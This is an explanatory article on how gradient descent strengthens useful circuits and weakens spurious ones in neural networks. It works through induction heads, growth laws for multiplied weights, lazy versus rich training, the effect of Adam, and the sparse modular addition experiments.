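# How gradient descent strengthens useful circuits and weakens others during neural network training

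## What a circuit is and what the claim says

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the programs behind modern language models and image classifiers. It adjusts a network in small steps so that its outputs come closer to the right ones. Since about 2020, researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have analyzed trained networks and described them as collections of circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The claim examined here is that gradient descent strengthens the circuits that help with a task and weakens the rest. *Easing Optimization Paths* (Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes, 2025) states it in nearly those words, and other writers had argued for informal versions since 2022.

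### How training works

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers in successive layers, with simple non-linear functions in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*. Large language models have billions of weights, which are random before training.

The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.11 if it was 0.9.

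The *gradient* lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $w$ is one weight and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, a small number that the engineer chooses. If a weight is 0.5, its gradient entry is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the weight moves to 0.498. Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times, usually on a fresh batch of examples each time. In practice, most training uses a refined version of this rule. For example, Odonnat and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients.

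Circuits do not appear in this rule, so any statement that a circuit grew or faded describes the combined effect of many small changes to individual weights. To follow those changes, researchers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saved dozens for each network design they studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

### The induction head

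The term "circuit" in its present sense comes from work on vision models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, made up of features (properties of the input that the network detects) and the weights that connect them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they found units that respond to curves at a particular angle. These units received input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through strong positive weights, which were arranged in the shape of the curve. The researchers then set all the weights by hand according to this account and got a detector that behaved much like the original.

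The running example is a copying circuit from language models, nearly all of which are now transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text, and every layer adds to it. An *attention head* is a component that moves information from one token's vector to another's. It computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token up to and including the current one. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger that token's share of attention, and the shares add up to one. The head then takes information from those tokens in proportion to their shares and adds it to the current token's vector.

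Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The copying circuit raises the probability of "sat" in four steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies into each token's vector a record of the token just before it. The vector at "sat" now holds the information that "cat" came before.
2. In a later layer, the *induction head* builds its keys from these records. The key at "sat" therefore stands for "cat".
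3. At the second "cat", the query also stands for "cat". It matches the key at "sat", and the induction head attends there.
4. The induction head copies "sat" forward and makes it more likely as the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens. If A came just before B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the circuit favours B. The two heads must sit in different layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so one-layer transformers have no induction heads. The circuit consists of the two heads and the weights that connect them. The previous-token head is a *sub-circuit* that does one step of the computation, and other circuits may also use its output.

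Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out this mechanism in a small two-layer model. They tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others does not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They could also identify the matching and copying in the weights. This is much harder in larger models, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour, as any head that produces this copying on repeated random sequences. Heads that pass this test may not all use the same mechanism. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that some ways of encoding word order allow a second algorithm for the same job.

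### Many circuits in one network

Odonnat and colleagues describe a network as a superposition of circuits, many of them laid over one another in the same set of weights. For simple transformers this has an exact mathematical meaning, which Elhage and colleagues derived. Each head *adds* its result to the token's vector, so one can multiply out the layers and obtain a sum with one term for each pathway, a pathway being one route from input to output through particular weights. For a one-layer transformer made only of attention heads, the scores for the next token at position $n$ are

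$$\text{scores}_n = W_U W_E\, t_n + \sum_h \sum_{m \le n} A^h_{n,m}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_m$$

The token at position $m$ is $t_m$. The weights $W_E$ turn tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ turns vectors into scores for the next token. At position $n$, head $h$ gives a share $A^h_{n,m}$ of its attention to position $m$, and $W^h_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from there. The term $W_U W_E\, t_n$ is the direct pathway, which skips the heads and can only encode which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

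The number of pathways grows quickly with depth. Two layers of twelve heads each give one direct pathway, 24 through a single head and 144 through two heads in succession, or 169 in all. Some pathways matter much more than others. When Elhage and colleagues removed the pathways through two heads in succession from their two-layer model, the loss changed little. The previous-token head still mattered because it changed *where* the induction head attended, which means it acted inside $A$ in the formula. A circuit can therefore include parts that influence a pathway without being on it.

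The formula leaves out the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention in full-size models. These neurons apply non-linear functions, which prevent such a clean split. For those models, "superposition of circuits" is a useful picture but has less mathematical support. Olah and colleagues use "superposition" differently, to mean that a single feature is spread over many neurons. They believe this kind of packing explains why one InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

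Where one circuit stops and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement, and Odonnat and colleagues call the definition "somewhat subjective". The first-layer head in the two-layer model attended mostly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two places back. A researcher has to decide whether that extra attention belongs to the copying circuit. Formal definitions do not remove this difficulty. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a graph of intermediate variables that leads from the input to the model's output on a chosen task, but points out that a trivial graph of this kind always exists.

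Automatic search has not settled which circuit performs a given computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that search methods recover structurally different circuits for the same computation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that the circuits from one such method change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Networks can also be described without circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers in the 1990s modelled some networks as machines that step between a fixed set of states.

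A researcher who searches for a circuit again at every checkpoint cannot easily tell whether the circuit has grown or the search has come out differently. It is safer to choose the components in advance and follow the same ones throughout training. *Circuit strength* then means how much the circuit contributes to the output or to performance, by a stated measure.

### The claim and its earlier versions

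Odonnat and colleagues hypothesize that, in general, "gradient descent reinforces useful circuits while pruning others". They argue that each update changes a weight according to how much it affects the output, and since circuits spread across the network, one update can strengthen several of them, including some that only happen to fit the current batch. Over many batches, these accidental gains and losses don't last, while a circuit that helps on every example keeps getting stronger and eventually dominates. They illustrate this with a one-layer transformer that learns to add up the first few numbers in a sequence.

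The update rule strengthens useful circuits almost by construction, but it does not weaken a circuit just for being useless. If a pathway makes no difference to the loss, its gradient is zero and the rule leaves its weights unchanged. The circuit weakens only if something else reduces its weights, such as gradients from other examples where it raises the loss, competition from another circuit, or a separate rule that shrinks all weights.

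Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposed one reason why training strengthens some circuits over others. He imagined a network that memorises two training examples. It can use two attention heads, one for each example, or a single head that recognises either input and gives the matching answer. Training strengthens each separate head only on that head's example, and may weaken it on all others. Both examples strengthen the combined head, so Pope expected it to replace the separate heads. He called a circuit "general" if it gets many *training* examples right. The combined head counts as general in this sense, though it still memorises and would probably fail on new inputs. Pope also used the idea to explain grokking, a network's late shift from memorising to generalising.

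The combined head in the example has an advantage only where the examples share weights. Updates act on weights, so if the head stores its two answers in separate weights, each answer still receives one push per pass through the data. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that once a memorising circuit gives the right answers with near certainty, almost no error remains and the gradient vanishes. How much training strengthens a circuit therefore depends on the remaining error as well as the number of examples the circuit serves. Pope said he had not tested the hypothesis. The experiments he proposed could show general circuits replacing narrow ones, but he was unsure how to show that more frequent reinforcement was the cause.

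A related idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which credits conversations with Pope, argues that reward shapes a program's internal computations and should not be thought of as the goal that the trained program pursues. If a robot earns reward for picking up trash, training builds up its routines for recognising trash and putting it away.

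Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as "not true in general" and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction also applies to circuits, because a gradient measures how changing each weight would affect the loss, not how much that weight contributed to the output. For example, a pathway with two weights in a row, 1 and 0, passes nothing on, but the gradient for the second weight can be large. Gradient descent can therefore strengthen a circuit that already works or build one from parts that were contributing nothing.

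### Three meanings of "prune"

Saying that training prunes a circuit can mean that the circuit's weights shrink, or that it loses influence over the output while its weights stay the same. In engineering, though, pruning usually means that a person deletes weights from the network, typically so that it takes less compute to run.

A small example shows how these meanings differ. An attention head reads two tokens, each with an input value of 1 and its own pathway to the output. Each pathway contributes its attention share times its value weight times its output weight. At the start, both tokens have an attention score of 0, so each gets a share of 0.5, and both pathways have a value weight of 4 and an output weight of 1. Training then raises token 1's attention score to 4 while token 2's stays at 0. It also changes pathway 1's value weight from 4 to 2 and its output weight from 1 to 2.

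| | Pathway 1 | Pathway 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share, before and after | 0.5, then 0.982 | 0.5, then 0.018 |
| Sum of squared value and output weights, before and after | 17, then 8 | 17, then 17 |
| Contribution to the output, before and after | 2, then 3.93 | 2, then 0.07 |

Pathway 2 has lost nearly all its influence, although its weights haven't changed. Pathway 1's weights have shrunk by the usual measure, but their product is still 4 and the pathway contributes almost twice as much as before. Deleting the pathway with the smaller weights would now remove pathway 1, which produces 98% of the output.

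Odonnat and colleagues use "pruning" to mean something close to what happened to pathway 2. They plotted the attention share, which fell for irrelevant tokens. *Pruning by training* therefore means that a circuit loses influence through training itself, regardless of how the size of its weights changes.

In trained networks too, the size of a neuron's weights can be a poor guide to its influence. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared two orders for deleting neurons from networks that had learned addition modulo 31, where only the remainder after division by 31 counts. One order started with the neurons whose outgoing weights were smallest. The other removed, at each step, the neuron whose absence raised the training loss least. In networks that spread the computation over many neurons, deleting by effect on the loss left a far smaller circuit at 95% test accuracy than deleting by weight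 size. The outgoing weights in those networks were nearly equal in size, so they gave little indication of which neurons the computation needed.

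## How a gradient update strengthens a pathway

The smallest pathway whose weights depend on each other has two of them. It multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then by $b$, so the output is $abx$. Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

The pathway's strength is $s = ab$, the share of the correct output that it supplies. The gradient entries for the two weights are

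$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1-ab)\,b \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -(1-ab)\,a$$

Each weight's gradient is the remaining error times the *other* weight. If $b$ is close to zero, changing $a$ makes almost no difference to the output, so $a$ gets a tiny update even when the error is large. Two small weights therefore change slowly at first, and as each one grows, the other changes faster.

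### The growth law

It is easier to follow many small steps if one treats training as continuous and measures time $t$ as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, $t = 1$ is 100 steps. Then $a$ grows at the rate $b(1-s)$ and $b$ at the rate $a(1-s)$, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(1-s)$$

Weights that start equal stay equal. In that case $a^2 + b^2 = 2s$, and the law becomes

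$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(1-s)$$

Growth therefore depends on how strong the pathway already is and on how much error remains. If both weights start at 0.1, the strength starts at 0.01 and follows $s = 1/(1 + 99e^{-2t})$:

| Time $t$ | Strength $s$ | Growth rate $2s(1-s)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
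| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The pathway grows slowly at first, even though the error is largest then, because it is too weak for changes in its weights to affect the output much. At the halfway point it grows 25 times faster than at the start. After that, the error approaches zero and the pathway saturates, which is the vanishing gradient that Shah described in his objection to Pope.

A single weight $w$ trained on the same example grows at a rate of $1 - w$, so it grows fastest at the beginning, whereas the two-weight pathway starts slowly because its weights are multiplied together. Starting from 0.01, the single weight gets halfway at $t \approx 0.7$ and reaches 0.99 at $t \approx 4.6$, the same time as the two-weight pathway.

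The same multiplication makes gradient descent slow at removing a pathway. If the correct output is 0 instead of 1, the law becomes $ds/dt = -2s^2$. A pathway of strength 1 then takes until $t = 49.5$ to fall to 0.01, more than ten times as long as the useful pathway took to grow from 0.01 to 0.99. The decline slows because, as the harmful pathway weakens, the error it causes and each weight's effect on the output both shrink.

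### Deep linear networks

The same law holds in networks with many weights, under certain conditions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived it in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no non-linear functions between them. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but it learns in the same uneven way because its weights still multiply one another.

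Saxe and colleagues divided the task into *modes*. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its size $y$ measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. They assumed that the inputs had been processed to remove correlations between them, and that the starting weights lined up with the modes. Each mode then learns independently of the others. In a network with two layers of weights that start equally strong, its strength obeys

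$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(y - s)$$

Larger modes grow sooner. From a starting strength of 0.01, a mode of size 1 reaches half its final strength at $t \approx 2.3$, and a mode of size 0.5 does so at $t \approx 3.9$. A network with several modes therefore learns the strongest regularities first, and its loss can fall in steps with plateaus between them. A mode usually runs through many hidden neurons, so it is not quite a literal pathway, but it behaves like one when the weights are rewritten in terms of modes.

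Saxe and colleagues also checked the formula in two networks that did not meet all its conditions. One was a linear network with small random starting weights, and the other had a non-linear function in its hidden layer. Both learned to associate 32 input patterns with 1,000 features each, and the formula approximated their learning curves reasonably well. The researchers cautioned that the result for the non-linear network probably depended on the task. The non-linear function is nearly a straight line for small inputs, so the formula should fit best early in training.

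The 2013 derivation also assumed that every step uses all the training data, but real training uses small batches, which make the gradient noisy. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added this noise to the model and found that it did not fundamentally change the sequence of plateaus and jumps. In their experiments, the results also held qualitatively when the starting weights were not aligned with the modes. The law is still untested in networks with attention, where a pathway's weights also affect which tokens the other weights act on.

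### Longer pathways and zero weights

If a pathway has $L$ equal weights in a row, each weight's gradient contains the product of the other $L - 1$. The growth law becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = L\, s^{\,2 - 2/L}\,(1-s)$$

The exponent on $s$ is 1 for two weights, 1.33 for three and 1.5 for four, so a weak pathway grows more slowly the longer it is. These are the times for pathways whose weights all start at 0.1:

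| Weights in the pathway | Starting strength | Time to reach 0.5 | Further time to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 49.7 | 1.3 |

The longer pathways stay weak for longer and then strengthen more abruptly. A pathway with four weights still has a strength below 0.01 at $t = 45$. The loss alone would show a long plateau and then a sudden drop, which matters for the debate about sudden new capabilities.

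Most of this delay comes from the tiny starting strength. If all the pathways start at a strength of 0.01, those with two, three and four weights get halfway at times 2.3, 3.8 and 4.7. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers to recognise handwritten digits, starting every mode at a strength of 0.001 and tuning the learning rate for each depth. The number of training steps needed levelled off as the networks got deeper. A weaker start also delays longer pathways more. Starting 100 times weaker adds about 2.3 to the time a two-weight pathway takes to get halfway, but multiplies the time for a four-weight pathway by about ten.

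In the extreme case, two of the weights are exactly zero, and the pathway gets no gradient, however useful it would be. Every gradient entry is a product that leaves out only one weight, so it still contains at least one zero. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz prove in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) that such points are *saddle points*, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. With $a = b = 0$, raising both weights together would lower the loss, raising one and lowering the other would increase it, and changing only one would have no effect.

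A pathway with only one zero weight can still learn, because that weight gets a gradient, as in the earlier pathway with weights 1 and 0. If the weights start with equal size and opposite sign, such as $a = 0.1$ and $b = -0.1$, the pathway's output has the wrong sign, so gradient descent shrinks both towards zero, and in exact arithmetic they never recover. Engineers choose starting weights at random, so exact zeros and exact opposites are very unlikely, but a pathway that starts near one of these points can take a long time to strengthen.

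### Why this is not selection among circuits

Gradient descent adjusts every weight according to the slope of the loss at the current weights. It doesn't test variants of the network, so training differs from natural selection among competing circuits. A *genetic algorithm* is closer to natural selection, because it makes random changes to a network, measures how well each variant performs and keeps the better ones.

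Gradient descent would leave the pathway with two zero weights unchanged, but a genetic algorithm could strengthen it. Suppose the algorithm moves each weight up or down by 0.1 at random. Half of the possible combinations give both weights the same sign, which produces a strength of 0.01 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.49. The algorithm would keep such a variant.

*Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* (Gao, 2021) gives an example where gradient descent has the advantage. A network contains two identical modules and a component that ruins the output whenever they disagree. A random mutation is very unlikely to change both modules in the same way, so a genetic algorithm tends to preserve them. Gradient descent changes both at once because the loss falls fastest in that direction.

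A smooth version with two weights makes this concrete. Let the loss be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(2 - \tfrac{u+v}{2}\right)^2 + 10(u-v)^2$$

with $u = v = 1$, which gives a loss of 0.5. The second term is the penalty for disagreement. Mutating $u$ alone to 1.1 raises the loss to 0.55, and selection rejects the change. The gradient is the same for both weights, since the penalty has no slope where they are equal. One step at a learning rate of 0.02 moves both to 1.01 and lowers the loss to 0.49.

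The size of the mutation matters. Mutating $u$ alone to 1.01 lowers the loss slightly, to 0.496, so selection would accept it. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) shows that a simple genetic algorithm with very small mutations follows the gradient on average, with added noise. Selection therefore differs most from gradient descent when the variants differ substantially, such as networks with different complete circuits. People usually mean this kind of selection when they say the best circuit wins.

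Gradient descent does not take into account how useful a circuit would be once complete. Suppose one pathway has strength 0.1 and a target of 0.5, and another, trained separately, has strength 0.0001 and a target of 1. Reaching the target would lower the first pathway's loss by 0.08 and the second's by 0.5. But by the two-weight law, the first grows 400 times faster at the start. So when Odonnat and colleagues write that gradient descent reinforces "useful" circuits, "useful" has to mean useful given the current weights.

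### Large starting weights and the lazy regime

The S-shaped curve depends on starting weights that are small and roughly equal. For unequal weights, $a^2$ and $b^2$ still grow at the same rate, so their difference $\delta = a^2 - b^2$ stays constant during training. The growth law can then be written as

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4s^2}\;(1-s)$$

This is a special case of a formula that *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) derives for a network with one hidden neuron. If $\delta$ is zero, it reduces to $2s(1-s)$. If $\delta$ is large, the square root hardly changes, and the pathway learns like a single weight, with no slow start.

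For example, $a = 2$ and $b = 0.005$ also give a starting strength of 0.01, but the pathway gets halfway at $t \approx 0.17$ instead of 2.3. The large weight changes by only 3% during training. The square root, which equals $a^2 + b^2$ and measures how readily the output responds to training, rises from 4 to about 4.5, whereas in the equal-weight example it rose from 0.02 to about 2.

Researchers call training *lazy* when this responsiveness stays nearly constant, and *rich* or *feature learning* when it changes substantially. A network can also be lazy because all its weights are large. Suppose two pathways, each made of two weights of size 10, have strengths of 100 and −100 and cancel out. To produce an output of 1, gradient descent changes the strengths to about 100.5 and −99.5, and each weight moves by just 0.25%. The output is now correct, but it would be odd to say that training built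 one circuit and pruned another. The claim that gradient descent strengthens useful circuits and weakens others is therefore most meaningful in the rich regime.

Which regime a network is in depends largely on choices made before training. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, argues that for very wide networks these choices reduce to a single scale, which sets how much the hidden layers change, and that rich training requires small initial outputs. He considers the rich regime the better description of practical networks. *Don't be lazy* (2025) compares two rules for setting up transformers of 2 to 128 layers and finds that the more compute-efficient one keeps every layer out of the lazy regime. This gives reason to expect feature learning in well-tuned language models, but it does not establish that their circuits grow along S-shaped curves.

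Kunin and colleagues found that unequal layers don't always make non-linear networks lazy. If the later layer starts with larger weights, the earlier layer learns faster, and its neurons can quickly change which inputs they respond to while their weights move only a short distance. In their experiments, starting weights like these also made grokking happen earlier.

### What Adam changes

Most language models are trained with Adam or a close relative, and Adam does not take steps in proportion to the gradient. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and its update is approximately

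$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is steady, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ have about the same size and the weight moves by about $\eta$ per step, whether the gradient is 0.1 or 0.0001. The limiting case is *sign descent*, in which every weight moves at the same speed and the gradient determines only the direction.

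Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, worked out how this alters the growth of modes in deep linear networks. For a pathway of $L$ equal weights below its target, sign descent gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = L\,s^{\,1 - 1/L}$$

With sign descent, pathways of two, three and four weights, all starting at 0.1, reach a strength of 0.5 at times 0.61, 0.69 and 0.74. Because the two methods take steps of different sizes, only the ratios between these times can be compared directly with those for gradient descent. Going from three weights to four adds only 7% to the time here, but it made gradient descent more than five times slower. A tiny starting strength also no longer causes a long delay. Starting both weights of the two-weight pathway at 0.01 instead of 0.1 delays the halfway point by only 0.09. Sign descent also removes a harmful pathway completely in a finite time,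 whereas gradient descent only brings its strength closer to zero.

Adam falls between the two laws. When the gradient is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the denominator is nearly constant and the step is again proportional to the gradient, so the slow start returns. Sabanayagam and Lucey obtained this result for a simplified Adam without running averages, and they present it as an explanation of a possible transition, not as a theorem about the real algorithm. They also studied Muon, a newer optimiser used for some very large models. Its idealised form follows the same law as sign descent.

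Jacobs and colleagues found results in image models that fit this account. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained it further on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. With a small learning rate, stochastic gradient descent (the version that uses batches) reached 19% accuracy and Adam reached 95%. Judging by the curvature of the loss, Adam also appeared to have moved further from a saddle point. However, gradient descent reached 94% with a larger, tuned learning rate, so much of the gap on this task came from step size. On a dataset of flower photographs, the gap after tuning was wider, with gradient descent at 62% and Adam at 81%, but it nearly vanished with a larger model of a different design.

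Under Adam, stronger pathways still grow faster than weaker ones, but by a smaller factor than under gradient descent. Because the weights still multiply, a two-weight pathway of strength 0.1 grows about 32 times faster under sign descent than one of strength 0.0001, compared with roughly 900 times faster under gradient descent with equal targets. If both weights are zero, neither gets an update, because their gradients are also zero. Adam also makes little progress on a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign from batch to batch, because $m$ stays small while $\sqrt{v}$ does not.

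## Why pathways that help only on some examples fade

The growth law describes one pathway trained alone. In a real network, many pathways add to the same output, and their updates all depend on the same error. Each update strengthens every pathway whose growth would have lowered the loss on that batch. Some of these are *spurious pathways*, which lower the loss on some training examples but do not reflect the rule that generates the answers.

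### One update strengthens many pathways

Odonnat and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a network receives each input joined to a copy of itself. The network can work out the answer from either half. A gradient update strengthens both routes, because each weight responds only to its own effect on the loss, and the network probably ends up with duplicate circuits.

Suppose a network has two pathways, each with two weights. Pathway 1 reads the first half of the input and pathway 2 reads the second. Their strengths are $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the correct output is 1, so both share the same remaining error, $1 - s_1 - s_2$. If both start at strength 0.01 with equal weights, they grow together and stop at 0.5 each. Either pathway could have produced the correct output alone, but no example distinguishes them, so training doesn't weaken either one.

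Duplicates also appear in trained transformers. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, with one group mattering most. At first, all three attention heads of their one-layer model attended mainly to the most important group. Later, each head specialised in a different group. In a simplified version, the heads started with equal attention weights, stayed identical and learned only the first pattern.

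Now suppose that the second half of the input copies the first in only half of the examples and is random in the rest. Let the correct output be the first half, $x_1$, and let the network compute $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with single weights to keep the algebra short. The pathway through $w_2$ is spurious. If the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, it changes on average at the rate

$$\frac{dw_2}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w_1 - w_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}w_2$$

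The first term comes from the examples with a copy, which strengthen the spurious pathway as long as some error remains. The second comes from the other examples, where $x_2$ only adds noise to the output. Starting from zero, the weights develop as follows:

| Time $t$ | Useful weight $w_1$ | Spurious weight $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
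| 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

The spurious pathway grows at first because it helps on the half of the examples that have a copy and does little harm on the others while it is weak. As the useful pathway removes the error, the examples with a copy stop strengthening the spurious pathway, and the others weaken it.

A pathway that helps on just some examples fades only if it also acts on others where it does harm. For example, a circuit might supply one person's birthday and be inactive in all other contexts. The gradient strengthens it when that birthday comes up and has no effect on it otherwise, so nothing in the loss weakens it.

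### Drift and noise

Some pathways fit a batch purely by chance. Suppose each update strengthens a useful pathway by $\mu$ on average, with a spread (standard deviation) of $\sigma$ because batches differ. A pathway that fits only by chance has the same spread but an average of zero. If the updates are independent, the useful part after $n$ updates is $n\mu$, while the accumulated accidents typically have size $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. For $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$:

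| Updates $n$ | Useful part $n\mu$ | Typical size of the noise $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

On a single update, the random part is ten times larger than the useful part. Their totals are equal after 100 updates, and after 10,000 the useful total is ten times larger. In general, the totals are equal after $n = (\sigma/\mu)^2$ updates, so a pathway that helps a tenth as much needs 100 times as many updates to stand out. Using batches with 100 times as many examples makes $\sigma$ ten times smaller, which cuts the updates needed by a factor of 100 but leaves the total number of examples needed the same.

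These numbers show how the two parts scale, but we can't use them to predict when a circuit will form, because in real training $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change with the strength of the pathway and the remaining error.

The noise also grows in absolute terms, from 10 to 100 between the second and third rows, so averaging alone weakens a spurious pathway only relative to useful ones. In attention, this relative weakness reduces the pathway's influence because the shares add up to one. Suppose the numbers in the table are changes to attention scores, in units of 0.01. After 100 updates, a useful token and a spurious token whose random changes happened to raise its score both score about 0.1 and get equal shares. After 10,000 updates, they score 10 and 1, and the spurious token's share is about 0.01%. Outside attention, spurious pathways weaken because, as in the copying example, a pathway strengthened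 by chance causes errors on new examples, and the updates that correct those errors weaken it again.

### When repetition doesn't help

The argument requires each batch to bring new noise, but training repeatedly on a small dataset repeats the same noise. A pass through $N$ examples adds about $N\mu$ to the useful part and $\sqrt{N}\,\sigma$ to the noise. As long as the weights have changed little, the next pass adds the same amounts in the same directions, so the ratio of the useful part to the noise stays at $\sqrt{N}\,\mu/\sigma$ however many passes follow. With the values above, 100 examples give a ratio of 1 after either one pass or a thousand.

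Consistent with this, Yüksel and colleagues found that their transformers learned fewer of the three patterns when trained on smaller datasets. With 600 training sequences, the model attended mainly to the two most important groups and only a little to the third, though its other weights could still overfit the noise in the data. A weak pattern needs more examples to be distinguishable from chance effects, just as a pathway with a smaller $\mu$ does.

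Even unlimited data does not help if the coincidence appears in all of it. If $x_2$ had equaled $x_1$ in every training example, the pathway through $w_2$ would have had the same positive average as the useful one.

### The sparse modular addition experiment

Odonnat and colleagues based their claim about pruning on a small task called sparse modular addition. The input is a sequence of 8 or 12 tokens, each a whole number from 0 to $p - 1$. The correct answer is the sum of the first five tokens modulo $p$, and the remaining tokens are irrelevant. With $p = 2$, for example, the answer for 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 is 1, because the first five tokens add up to 3, which is odd.

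The one-layer transformer gives each token a vector that encodes its value and position. A single attention step compares these vectors with one learned query and combines them into one vector for the whole sequence. A small network of ordinary neurons then turns that vector into the answer. The standard version has about 10,000 weights.

To see what individual updates did, the researchers plotted the attention shares for a fixed sequence of eight 3s. Each pass through the training data had 64 batches of 32 examples. In the first passes, some batches raised the attention on the last three tokens, which were irrelevant. The researchers attribute this to circuits that could memorise particular batches. Attention on these tokens fluctuated, while attention on the first five tended to rise and was nearly all of the total by the end.

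They also found that with $p = 2$, the network computed the odd-or-even answer in two steps. The attention step first sorted the sequences into six clusters, one for each possible sum (0 to 5) of the first five tokens. The neurons then mapped each cluster to 0 or 1. Gradient descent strengthened the first step, a counting sub-circuit, because the second step could use its output.

### What attention maps can miss

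The evidence for the pruning claim comes largely from these attention maps, but attention is an unreliable measure of what a network uses. For example, the maps show that with $p = 2$ the network attended to the *zeros* among the first five tokens, from which it inferred the number of ones. The ones therefore received little attention, although changing any of them would change the answer.

A network can also learn to ignore a token's information while still attending to the token. In *Clustering Head*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) studied the same task with vectors of only two numbers, so that they could plot every step. In many of their networks, some attention stayed on irrelevant tokens, but the value matrix, which determines what attention copies from each token, mapped the different values of such a token to nearly the same point. The token's value therefore made almost no difference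 to the result, even though an attention map would show the pathway as unpruned.

Other networks in the same study still depended on irrelevant tokens. In one of them, the combined vector changed with the sixth token, so the later neurons had to separate more clusters. The final attention patterns also resembled the random patterns at the start of training, so the surviving pathways depended on both the starting weights and the task.

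The researchers also trained 20 networks and treated a test accuracy above 90% as a success. The networks that succeeded had more active neurons than those that failed, so learning the rule was not associated with shutting down more of the network. A later paper on the same task, *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, also reports that counting circuits "naturally emerge during training".

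A more direct test would be to change the irrelevant tokens at each checkpoint and measure how much the output changes. If the output changed less at later checkpoints, that would be evidence that training had pruned the influence of those tokens, wherever in the network the pruning happened.

### A curriculum that changes the outcome

Odonnat and colleagues also tried a harder version of the task, with $p = 4$, 12 tokens and 2,048 training examples. Networks trained on it from scratch memorised the examples and failed on new ones. With a *curriculum*, which means training on an easier task first, the network generalised after 3,000 passes through data with $p = 2$ and 7,000 more with $p = 4$. In a version with two-number vectors, the six clusters from the first stage became 16, one for each possible sum from 0 to 15. The *Clustering Head* study found a similar benefit from training on $p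 = 2$ before $p = 3$.

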